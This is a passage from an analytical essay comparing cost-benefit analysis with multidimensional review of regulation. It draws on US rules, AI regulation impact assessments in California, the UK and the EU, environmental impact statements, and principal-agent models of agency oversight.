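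The difference arises because agencies often misjudged how much effect a rule would have. If an agency expects 1,000 plants to buy a $1 million filter and only 700 do, the total cost is 30% lower than predicted, even though the agency got the price of the filter right. But the air is also dirtier than predicted, so the agency overestimated the benefits too. Overestimated costs are therefore weak evidence that a rule was better than it looked.

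Later work supports this reading. In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22, underestimated it for 14 and got it about right for 11. Harrington reanalyzed the evidence in 2006 and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio. All these studies could cover only rules whose effects someone had later measured, and those rules may not be typical. Dudley regrets that the 2023 draft of the circular gave agencies no guidance on planning such follow-up studies when they write a rule.

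### Effects in the distant future

Over long periods, the discount rate can matter more than everything else in the formula. A benefit of $1 billion fifty years from now is worth $372 million today at a rate of 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. At 7%, preventing 29 deaths fifty years from now counts about as much as preventing one today.

Nobody can observe the right discount rate for effects so far in the future. The 2023 draft derived a default of 1.7% from thirty years of government bond yields. Dudley objects that the Federal Reserve had held yields down for part of that time, and that no one knows enough to pick a single number. She wants agencies to report results at several rates. That is honest about the uncertainty, but if a rule's benefits exceed its costs at 2% and not at 7%, the official still has to decide how much weight to give future people.

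### What Circular A-4 requires now

Circular A-4 settles many of these choices for US agencies in advance. Sunstein considers this a strength because the guidance binds agencies until the government formally changes it, so an agency cannot choose a convenient discount rate for one rule, and officials need not reopen the hardest questions every time. But the government has changed the guidance twice in a little over a year. Sunstein also thinks the hardest questions rarely arise in practice.

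| Choice | 2003 version, now in force | 2023 version, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, both reported | 2% by default |
| Rich and poor | Describe the distribution separately | May add a weighted total beside the ordinary one |
| Effects abroad | Focus on US residents | Count them in the main analysis in more cases |
| Uncertainty | Average outcome, with ranges | More room to give bad outcomes extra weight |
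| Baseline | The world without the statute | May assume the statute's own requirements |

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal that same month. Its 2% rate was a late change from the draft's 1.7%, according to the journal version of that paper.

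Restoring the old text left open whether it needed updating. Cordes objected to weights but thought that research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial revision. The reversal also left federal guidance inconsistent. Circular A-94, which covers government spending, was revised in a similar way in 2023, and the revised version was still in force when Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* discussed the two documents in 2025. An analyst could then have used different discount rates for the same flood wall, depending on whether the government built it or ordered landowners to build it.

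### The EPA stops pricing some health benefits

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar figure on the health effects its rules avoid. It announced the decision in a rule on emissions from gas turbines (Mondaq, 2026). The agency said the figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, and that it would leave them out while it looked for better techniques. It would still estimate how much each rule cut emissions.

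The New York Times ran the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars." A law professor called the position nihilistic for treating environmental safeguards as having essentially no benefits, and Harvard's school of public health warned of serious consequences for health. Mondaq's legal commentary is calmer. The part of the Clean Air Act behind the turbine rule requires the EPA to find the best proven technology, taking its cost into account. It does not require the agency to weigh that cost against health benefits, and an appeals court held in 1973 that the agency did not need a quantified cost-benefit analysis. The decision therefore did not change how the law required the EPA to set turbine limits.

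The EPA is right that a single health figure can look too precise, but a range would fix that. In the same rule, the agency published a twentyfold range for the fall in nitrogen oxide emissions in 2032, from 15 to 296 tons. Dropping the health figures while keeping the costs in dollars distorts any comparison. Sunstein's air rule would show $900 million in costs and nothing in the benefits column. The deaths prevented might still appear elsewhere in the document, but anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the rule was worthless.

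### California's rules on automated decisions

The same problems appear in the few cost-benefit analyses of AI rules. California requires many businesses that use software to make significant decisions about consumers, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, to tell the consumers and let them opt out. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined the state's official cost estimate, which economists in Berkeley and at California State University prepared.

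The economists assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time in the first year at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law the rules would cover, so they averaged the total costs for a quarter, half and all of them, which gave $835 million for the first year. For each later year they assumed 15% to 30% of that, or $125 million to $250 million. These figures do not measure the value to a job applicant of being able to refuse a decision by software.

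Rinehart objects to the averaging because he thinks the top estimate for a rule meant for every business should include every business. If each spends 360 hours, the first year costs $1.7 billion. He adds that small firms would have to hire outside engineers, at a market rate he puts at $395 an hour, which raises the figure to $7.4 billion. The lowest official assumptions give $286 million. The estimate for one year of one rule thus varies by a factor of 26, depending only on the number of firms, the hours and the wage.

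Rinehart's ten-year totals seem to contain another kind of error, a tenfold slip. He puts the official estimate for the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion in today's money, but the annual figures he quotes, discounted at his rate of 2%, come to only about $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. An outsider can find such a mistake in a few minutes with a calculator, which is an advantage of single-measure review.

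To check the hours, he asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers. Claude and Grok estimated 450 to 730 hours for the first year, well above the official figure, while ChatGPT estimated 80 to 300. He concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but the chatbots' guesses are weak evidence. He also cites better evidence, a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. In 76 of them, the agencies had not converted the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went both ways, an analyst cannot correct for them simply by raising every estimate.

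### The British assessment of AI regulation

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) uses a broader CBA to compare three options with doing nothing. Existing regulators could follow voluntary principles, they could have a legal duty to consider those principles, or a new central regulator could enforce binding rules like those the EU was planning. The table gives each option's net present value over ten years in millions of pounds, with the best and worst results from the department's tests of its assumptions.

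| Option | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Net value | Best result tested | Worst result tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | 203 | 36 | −168 | −82 | −399 |
| Legal duty (preferred) | 387 | 36 | −351 | −261 | −786 |
| Central regulator | 7,567 | 57 | −7,510 | −4,354 | −21,861 |

Every option had a net cost in every test. On the total alone, doing nothing ranked first and the voluntary principles second. The department still preferred the legal duty, because it expected the duty to reduce harm more than voluntary principles would, at a much lower cost than a central regulator. It had not put a money value on the effects that decided its choice.

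The only benefit counted is extra demand for AI products from customers who trust them more. The assessment gives no figure for preventing discrimination, injury or loss of privacy, although these harms were the reason for regulating. On the cost side, the worst case for the central regulator has 33% of AI systems counted as high-risk instead of 8%, which almost triples the loss. For several other inputs, including the share of businesses that would act on the rules, officials wrote "No evidence to support this estimate."

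The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology treated the uncertainty about costs as a further reason to avoid a central regulator. That inference is weak, because officials tested the effect of higher costs but could not test the effect of greater harms. The central regulator would cost about £7.2 billion more than the preferred option. The important question was whether it would prevent that much more harm in ten years, and officials could not answer that from the total.

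The government had commissioned some of the groundwork from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which published *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* in 2023. The report priced compliance work, regulators' staff, lower investment, sales lost to bans, and gains in trust. It left out effects on trade and the harm that regulation would prevent, for lack of data. When a regulator bans a harmful product, the lost sales are therefore counted as a cost but the avoided harm is not counted as a benefit, so a rule looks worse the more harmful products it removes.

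Bans also caused the largest losses in the model. Frontier Economics assumed that a central regulator would ban 3.2% of AI firms and that existing regulators, with their better knowledge of each industry, would ban half as many, 1.6%. It based the halving on conversations with an AI expert and several firms. The central regulator therefore caused twice the loss of sales from bans, a result the consultants call "assumption-driven". To estimate how trust affects purchases, they used a study of online shopping.

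Some inputs differed considerably between the two documents, although both date from March 2023. The consultants, Frontier Economics, started from 1,506 AI firms in 2020, while the department used a newer count of 3,269. The consultants assumed a central regulator would have 500 staff, and the department assumed 300. For existing regulators, the department assumed that 0.32% of systems would be banned, a fifth of the consultants' figure, though for a lighter set of rules. The consultants warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone, because a key benefit of regulation appeared only in the text.

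Three years later, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assessed four options for using copyrighted works to train AI. Because the evidence was changing so quickly, it put no money value on any option's costs and benefits and named no preferred option. It described the likely effects on artists, developers and the wider economy, and listed the evidence still needed. This avoided the false precision of 2023 but gave ministers no ranking. The existing law, whose costs nobody has added up either, stays in place until they choose.

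## What judging on many dimensions costs in labour and mistakes

The UK government's copyright assessment described the effects of four options but did not rank them for ministers. In every multidimensional review, someone still has to decide from the list of effects which option is best, and each way of doing so has its own weaknesses.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

The simplest method is unaided judgment. In a letter of 1772, Benjamin Franklin described dividing half a sheet of paper into two columns, pro and con, and adding reasons over three or four days before estimating their weights. Sinden, in *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, treats this as the model of informal analysis. Franklin found that he judged better with all the reasons in view, though he did not think anyone could weigh them with the precision of algebra. The method takes little labour, but two honest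 people can reach opposite verdicts from the same sheet, and an outsider cannot show which of them is mistaken.

Reviewers can instead set a minimum standard on every dimension and reject any option that falls short on one. Outsiders can check this easily, but several options may pass, or none. Under strict priority, reviewers rank the dimensions and compare the options on the most important one, looking at the next only to break a tie. This nearly always produces a winner, but a tiny advantage on the top dimension outweighs any advantage on the others, however large.

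In weighted scoring, reviewers give each option a score s on each dimension, give each dimension a weight w, and add up the products:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

The weights usually sum to one, and the option with the highest V ranks first. V has the same form as the sum in CBA, but it is measured in points that reviewers assign rather than in dollars.

Suppose a government is choosing between two rules for AI developers. One requires them to test their models before release, and the other only requires them to disclose what they know about the risks. Reviewers score each rule from 0 to 10.

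| | Mandatory testing | Disclosure alone | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Innovation | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Distribution | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total with weights A** | **6.4** | **5.9** | | |
| **Total with weights B** | **6.0** | **6.2** | | |

Moving one tenth of the total weight from safety to innovation reverses the result. If the weight on distribution stays at 0.2, testing ranks first whenever safety has a weight above about 0.43. No evidence can show that the right weight is 0.45 and not 0.40, and an official who wants a particular answer can easily find weights that produce it. Publishing the threshold helps, because decision-makers then need to agree only on whether safety should get more than about 43% of the weight.

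The other methods are no more stable. If every score must be at least 5, disclosure passes and testing fails on innovation. Raising the safety minimum to 6 makes both rules fail. Under strict priority, testing wins if safety comes first, and disclosure wins if innovation does.

### Mistakes in the scores

Reviewers can also count the same thing twice. Suppose they use weights B, under which disclosure wins, and then add public trust as a fourth dimension with a weight of 0.2. People trust AI mainly when they think it is safe, so the reviewers reuse the safety scores of 8 and 5 for trust. Once they rescale the weights to sum to one, testing wins 6.3 to 6.0, although neither rule has changed.

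The result also depends on how reviewers set the ends of each scale. Some stretch each scale so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 10. The one-point gap on distribution then becomes a ten-point gap, and with weights B, testing wins by 6 to 4. A weight therefore means little unless the reviewers also state the range of outcomes it covers.

A single score also hides uncertainty. An 8 for safety may mean that every expert would give an 8, or that half would give a 10 and half a 6. With weights A, testing ranks first only if its safety score is above 7. If the experts' scores range from 5 to 9, a lead of half a point is weak evidence that testing is the better rule. Reviewers can report ranges, but with several dimensions there are soon more combinations than a busy official will read.

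Judging on more dimensions also takes more labour. Comparing two options on three dimensions takes six scores, while comparing five options on seven dimensions takes 35. The scoring may also require more people, because those who understand compliance costs rarely understand discrimination law.

### The record of environmental impact statements

US agencies already do this kind of work when they write environmental impact statements. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required them to consider a major project's environmental effects before approving it. The R Street Institute (2021) put the median length of a statement at 490 pages in 2016 and 312 in 2019, compared with a historical median of 397.

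*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, covers 1,903 statements. The median time to complete one fell from 3.6 years for those finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, and the share completed within two years rose from 24% to 41%. A few took far longer, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years. Members of Congress who want faster reviews tend to cite higher figures. A study mentioned in the Associated Press's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) found that reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years.

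The council's figures measure elapsed time, not labor, and include pauses that the applicant, Congress or a local dispute may have caused. About 99% of environmental analyses under NEPA take a shorter form than a full statement. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. A statement's decision cost should include only the delay it causes. If a project with net benefits of $50 million a year needs two years to find financing and its statement takes 2.2 years, the statement costs about $10 million for the extra 0.2 years of delay, rather than $110 million for the full 2.2 years.

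Hurrying may also create legal problems. R Street found that agencies that spent longer on their documents tended to do better in court, and that the Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. These are only correlations, and logging decisions may attract lawsuits however long the staff take.

There is less evidence on whether the forecasts come true. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) checked the predictions for 28 British projects through site visits, interviews and documents. They could check only 488 of the 865 predictions, and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of those checked but only 44% of the total. Older audits in the United States and Australia were less favorable, and some of the American forecasts passed mainly because they were too vague to be clearly wrong.

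AASHTO's *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from the association of US state transportation departments, describes information on the accuracy of these predictions as limited or nonexistent. In CBA, by contrast, agencies had written down numbers, so Harrington and his colleagues could show that the agencies had overestimated the costs of half the rules they studied. When nearly half of all predictions are impossible to check, nobody can tell how much harm the mistakes do or learn much from them.

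### How the courts and Congress have narrowed the statements

In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to leave effects out of environmental reviews. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarizes the case, which concerned an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The US Surface Transportation Board had published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, then approved the line because it judged that the transportation and economic benefits outweighed the environmental effects. An appeals court held that the board should also have considered the effects of upstream and downstream projects, such as oil wells and refineries.

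The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railroad, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference in these cases. Judges should accept an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail that fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", according to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court need not always suspend a project's approval while an agency redoes part of its analysis.

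The ruling should reduce decision cost, because agencies that fear lawsuits less can write shorter statements. It may also increase error cost. SCOTUSblog reported that the railroad would quadruple production at Utah's largest oil fields, and an agency can now leave the consequences of that production out of the comparison. Even after thousands of pages, the board made its final choice by unaided judgment, and the document's length did not make that choice any easier for an outsider to check.

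Congress has been moving in the same direction. Amendments in 2023 set a two-year deadline for a full statement. A much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed the Senate by 62 to 33 in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). The House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it to President Trump, who supports it. The bill would give opponents only 150 days to file many kinds of lawsuit, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026).

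As introduced, the bill would also exempt more projects and, apart from the option of doing nothing, limit agencies to alternatives that meet the project sponsor's goals (National Law Review, *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews*, 2026). An agency reviewing a gas plant might then never compare it with a solar farm, so even a review that covers many kinds of impact could miss the best choice. Supporters expect the bill to bring cheaper energy sooner, while many environmental groups expect more pollution and fewer chances for communities to object.

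### The European Commission's assessment of the AI Act

The EU's integrated assessments are meant to cover economic, social and environmental effects together. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, compared five options with keeping the existing rules. Officials rated each option against four objectives on a scale from 0 (no better than the existing rules) to +++ (much better). They also asked whether each was cost-effective, proportionate and consistent with other EU policies. The table converts their written conclusions to that scale and omits consistency, on which options 3, 3+ and 4 did equally well.

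| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Cost-effective | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: voluntary label | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | Yes | Yes |
| 2: separate rules for particular uses | + | + | + | + | Yes | Yes |
| 3: binding rules for high-risk AI | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Yes | Yes |
| 3+: the same, with voluntary codes for other AI | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ | Yes | Yes |
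| 4: binding rules for all AI | +++ | ++ | +++ | ++ | No | No |

The Commission chose option 3+, which has nine plus signs, over option 4, which has ten. Officials rejected option 4 because it was neither cost-effective nor proportionate, so they were in effect applying minimum standards rather than adding up the plus signs.

However, option 4 failed both tests because covering many low-risk AI systems would be expensive. The same expense also lowered its rating on the single market, so the officials counted one fact three times. This probably did not change the result, since failing either test was enough to rule it out. Option 3+ beat option 3 by a single plus sign, which stood for the extra trust that voluntary codes might create. The officials did not know how many companies would adopt the codes.

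The Commission's staff covered the dimensions very unevenly. The Commission said it had paid particular attention to fundamental rights, but in the chapter on impacts its staff wrote about ten pages on economic effects and less than two on rights, with more detail in an annex. Social and environmental effects got about a page each. The staff gave figures in euros only for the costs. They expected rules on training data to reduce discrimination in hiring, for example, but did not estimate how many applicants this would help. They listed both environmental harms and benefits, such as more electricity use for computing and less fertilizer use on farms, without working out which were larger.

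Although one assessment cannot show how the EU's reviews usually turn out, this one concerned a major law and had passed an internal check on the second attempt, according to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*.

### The dispute over the cost of the AI Act

The cost figures came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared. The study estimated the cost of meeting the law's main duties for an average AI system, assuming that such a system cost €170,000 to develop.

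| Duty | Cost per system | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Only suppliers that do not already follow good practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User, each year |

The five figures add up to €29,277, or 17% of the cost of development. The Commission counted only the three duties that every supplier would face, a little over €10,000 in total. It assumed that companies would have done about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or 4–5% of development costs. If the law covered all AI, the total would be about €3 billion, based on AI investment of up to €65 billion in 2025. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, so it estimated a total of €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million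 for outside checks.

ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), a critical paper from an American technology think tank, put the cost far higher, at more than €30 billion by 2025. The researchers behind the original study replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the critics had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment over five years. The higher of the two forecasts in the Commission's assessment is €182 billion of investment from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion, which is consistent with their explanation.

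Three changes account for the whole gap between the two sides. Counting 2025 alone reduces the estimate from €31 billion to €11 billion. Counting only high-risk systems, which CEPS put at 10% of the total, reduces it to €1.1 billion. Using 4.5% instead of 17% reduces it to €0.3 billion, in the middle of the Commission's range. CEPS was clearly right about the high-risk systems, because the main duties apply only to them. The last step is more doubtful. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, point out that the Commission left out some categories of cost that its own study had included, and that the critics missed this.

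The Commission's totals also exclude the cost of setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its products. CEPS had estimated this at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that such a cost would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40%, assuming sales of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. CEPS had pointed out in its 2021 reply to earlier critics that only firms with no such system would pay the full amount.

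But the burden on those firms could be even heavier than Voss suggested. According to the Commission's figures, the average small or medium-sized firm adds €174,000 of value a year, less than the lowest estimate of the cost of setting up the system. The officials had assumed that companies facing outside checks already had such a system.

The annexes to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticise the EU study on different grounds, saying that it counted compliance costs but not the wider effects on markets and trust. Still, outsiders could find out exactly why two estimates of compliance costs differed a hundredfold, which nobody could do for the difference between a rating of two plus signs and a rating of three.

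### The case for several dimensions

Farber, writing on Legal Planet, would keep most of the work in a regulatory impact analysis and drop the dollar total. He thinks it unsatisfactory to put a price on a child's asthma attack or an avoided prison rape. He also argues that few politicians or journalists understand terms such as the discount rate, and that officials tend to neglect dignity and inequality even when they are free to consider them. He would give agency heads the answers to five questions:

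- How bad is the problem?
- How far would the rule fix it?
- What would the rule cost, and what economic benefits would it bring?
- How would it affect values such as equality, human rights and the interests of future generations?
- What tradeoffs have legislators, regulators and private individuals made in similar cases?

The AI Act assessment supports part of this argument. Officials noted that some recruitment software might be profitable only if its supplier did not have to prevent discrimination against women, and they said that women's right not to be discriminated against should prevail over the lost business. A plain CBA would count the lost sales as a cost, and readers would not see from the total that this choice had been made. But the officials did not estimate how much harm each option would prevent, so they left Farber's second question largely unanswered. The British government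 published a money total for its AI rules and still chose an option for reasons it had not priced. Written notes beside a total can therefore also show readers some of the choices behind it.

Sinden thinks critics and defenders of cost-benefit analysis often mean different things by it. Critics attack the most formal kind, in which analysts price everything and look for the exact level of regulation with the greatest net benefit. Defenders describe something closer to Franklin's two columns of pros and cons. She prefers the informal kind and warns of "failed formalism", which can arise when an agency does not make clear how formal its analysis is meant to be. Weighted scores can have the same problem, because totals of 6.4 and 5.9 look like measurements even when they are based on a committee's quick guesses.

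Rose-Ackerman, in *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place*, would limit cost-benefit analysis to rules that correct a market failure and have limited effects over the short to medium term. In those cases an agency can treat the rest of the world as fixed, as a company does when choosing an investment. She does not think the method works for climate change, nuclear accidents or the loss of species, where the effects may be catastrophic, irreversible and spread over generations. She wants politically responsible officials, not economists, to decide how much weight to give future people. She would have analysts first test whether that weight affects the choice of policy, since one policy is sometimes best under almost any assumption.

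Catastrophes are hard to judge on a money scale because the result can depend on a guess about how likely they are. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard that rules it out costs $3 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the safeguard is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs. For an event that has never happened, the evidence may not favor either figure. In *Rethinking the Role of Cost-benefit Analysis*, Farber proposes a different approach to climate change, in which governments would cut emissions to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe and adapt with plans that work acceptably across a broad range of scenarios.

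Listing catastrophe separately still leaves its probability unknown. In a weighted score, good marks for innovation and cost could still outweigh a terrible mark for catastrophic risk. The argument supports a minimum standard, such as a maximum tolerable chance of disaster, much better than it supports weighing many dimensions against each other. An agency could combine such a limit with a CBA of the options that meet it. Rose-Ackerman suggests something similar for smaller problems, where she would treat severe harm to a narrow group as a side constraint on the search for net benefits. Either way, someone has to estimate whether an option stays within the limit. The audits of impact statements checked forecasts about individual building projects, so they are little help in judging how well reviewers would do this.

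## How the form of review affects shirking and drift

Even honest and diligent officials would make the mistakes described so far. Real agencies also cut corners and favor rules they like, and someone outside the agency has to notice. The form of the review partly determines how easy that is.

### Posner's argument for an easy check

An agency usually knows more about a proposed rule than the president or Congress does, and it may want the rule more than they would if they had the same facts. In his 2001 article *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Eric Posner argues that CBA is best understood as a way for elected officials and courts to control agencies. An overseer can reward or punish an agency only if it can check the agency's work, and a simple quantitative procedure is easier to check. The overseer's staff can look up the prices, redo the sum and compare the discount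 rate with the official one, but they have no similar way to check an official's judgment that a rule is, all things considered, worth having.

In Posner's model, the agency has private information about a rule's effects, and CBA forces it to share that information. Suppose, as an invented example, that the president would see a net gain of $60 million from each of 30% of an agency's proposals and a net loss of $40 million from each of the other 70%. The agency wants all of them. If the president cannot tell the good proposals from the bad, approving them all would lose an average of $10 million per proposal, so the president blocks them all. If a reliable analysis identifies the good proposals, the president approves those and gains an average of $18 million per proposal submitted, while the agency gets 30% of its rules instead of none.

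The model therefore predicts that CBA can increase regulation, although many of its critics expect the opposite. The result depends on how much the president already trusted the agency. If half of the proposals were good, the president would approve all of them even without an analysis, and requiring one would halve the number of new rules. If the president and the agency wanted the same rules, the analysis would add nothing to the president's control.

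The cost of checking also matters. In the first example, the information is worth $18 million per proposal, so the president would pay $5 million in staff time and delay to check a cost-benefit total, but would go back to blocking everything if checking seven separate assessments cost $25 million.

Similarly, the threat of punishment deters shirking only if OIRA catches it often enough. Suppose a careful analysis costs an agency $2 million more than a careless one, and having OIRA return a rule costs it $10 million in delay and embarrassment. The agency saves money on average by being careless unless OIRA catches at least one careless analysis in five.

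None of this requires the president to care about economic efficiency. A president who mainly wanted to help poor families could order agencies to use a weighted total, and OIRA could check it just as easily if the weights were fixed in advance. Posner's argument is a good case for procedures that outsiders can check, but a weaker case for counting only money.

### Work that the overseer cannot see

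An overseer who can check only part of the work may distort the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, have a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which nobody scores. This multitask problem helps explain why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. An AI developer that knows which tests a government will run has a similar reason to concentrate on those tests.

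Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, apply the idea to government agencies. Their overseer can be a court or OIRA, and it can only accept or reject a rule. OIRA has no formal veto, but in practice it can hold up a rule indefinitely. The overseer sees only some of the agency's effort and can't see the quality of the rule, so it has to infer the quality from the effort it sees.

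Different reviewers can see different kinds of agency effort. A court can easily see whether an agency followed the required steps, compiled a detailed record and answered objections, but it may be a poor judge of the science. OIRA's staff are likely to be good at checking costs and benefits that the agency has put on a common scale. They may be much worse at judging fairness, the public's attitude to a risk, or some kinds of environmental harm.

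Unlike the teachers in the simplest version of the story, the agency in this model wants good results too. It just doesn't want to work as hard for them as the overseer would like. An example shows what happens. Let the quality of a rule be

quality = 2√a + 2√b

where a is visible effort, b is hidden effort, and each unit of either costs the agency 1. The first unit of effort on a task does more good than the second. An extra bit of visible effort adds quality at a rate of 1/√a, so the agency stops when that rate falls to 1, at a = 1. The same goes for b.

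| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency left alone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Overseer demands quality 5 | 2.25 | 1 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Cheapest way to reach quality 5 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 5 | 3.125 |

Suppose the overseer thinks that having no rule is as good as having a rule of quality 5, so it rejects anything worse. It can't see b, but it can work out that the agency will choose b = 1. It therefore approves the rule only if 2√a + 2 is at least 5, which requires a to be at least 2.25. The agency chooses a = 2.25, which is more than twice as much visible work as it would otherwise have done, but it does no more hidden work.

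The agency and the overseer would both prefer an even split between visible and hidden effort, but the agency can't credibly promise one. If the overseer approved the rule after seeing 1.5625 units of visible effort, the agency would still do only one unit of hidden effort. The rule's quality would then be 4.5, so the overseer is right to refuse.

As a result, the agency doesn't propose some worthwhile rules. Suppose a rule of quality 5 is worth 3.2 more to the agency than no rule. The agency won't propose it, because getting it approved costs 3.25. With an even split, the agency could produce a slightly better rule, of quality 5.02, for about 3.15, and both sides would gain. The same happens to any rule worth between 3.125 and 3.25 to the agency.

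That range is narrow because the example assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. In the original model, each extra unit costs more than the last, as it would in an office where the staff are already busy, so an agency that does more visible work does less hidden work. If total effort x costs x²/4, for example, the agency on its own still chooses one unit of each. To get a rule of quality 5 approved, it now does about 4.2 units of visible work and only 0.2 units of hidden work, at a cost of 4.8. An even split would cost 2.4, so the agency gives up any rule worth between 2.4 and 4.8 to it.

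The distortion can also be smaller than this, or even disappear. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson point out that some kinds of work make each other more productive. For example, making a rule easier to enforce is more useful if the rule is efficient, and making a rule more efficient is more useful if it is easy to enforce. If the connection is strong enough, an agency that has to do more visible work will also do more hidden work. Their main results hold when the connection is moderate, but not when it is very strong.

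In the model, the agency has no reason to hide its work from the overseer. If the hidden effort in the first example became visible, the agency could show that it had split its effort evenly and save 0.125. The model therefore gives little support to laws that force agencies to disclose more. It better supports hiring overseers who understand more of what agencies do, or making disclosure cheaper. OIRA did hire more staff with scientific training, although no reviewer can be an expert in everything. But the conclusion depends on the agency and the overseer sharing basic values, such as health and efficiency, and disagreeing only about how to trade them off. An agency serving a favored company would have reason to hide its work.

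### Adding one more dimension

Suppose that, in the same example, the government moves toward multidimensional review. Reviewers add the effect on poor households as a third dimension, and effort d on it adds 2√d to the quality of the rule. Left alone, the agency would do one unit of each kind of work, for a quality of 6. As before, the overseer demands 25% more, which is now 7.5.

If the overseer can check the agency's work on poor households, it can ask for more of that work, and the agency spreads the extra visible effort over two tasks. If the overseer can't check that work, the agency has to do all the extra work on the one task the overseer can see.

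| Form of review | Cheapest possible cost | Actual cost | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, one of them checkable | 3.125 | 3.25 | 4% |
| A third dimension that the overseer can check | 4.69 | 4.78 | 2% |
| A third dimension that the overseer cannot check | 4.69 | 5.06 | 8% |

Adding a dimension to the review halves the waste if someone outside the agency can judge the work on it, and doubles the waste if nobody can. The number of dimensions therefore matters less than whether outsiders can judge the work on each one. A government could reasonably add a dimension that has a published measure and an office that knows how to use it, and leave out an equally important one that nobody can verify.

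The example also makes the favorable assumption that the agency cares about poor households. An agency that doesn't care will do no hidden work on them. It will submit a page of standard phrases instead of a real study if the overseer can't tell them apart.

A dimension that the overseer can't check can also make drift worse. Masur and Posner warn that an agency can justify almost any rule by asserting that the rule's unpriced benefits are large enough. An overseer who can't check such claims must either accept them all, which lets through rules that agencies simply like, or ignore them all, which returns the review to a single measure.

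### Why shirking and drift need different overseers

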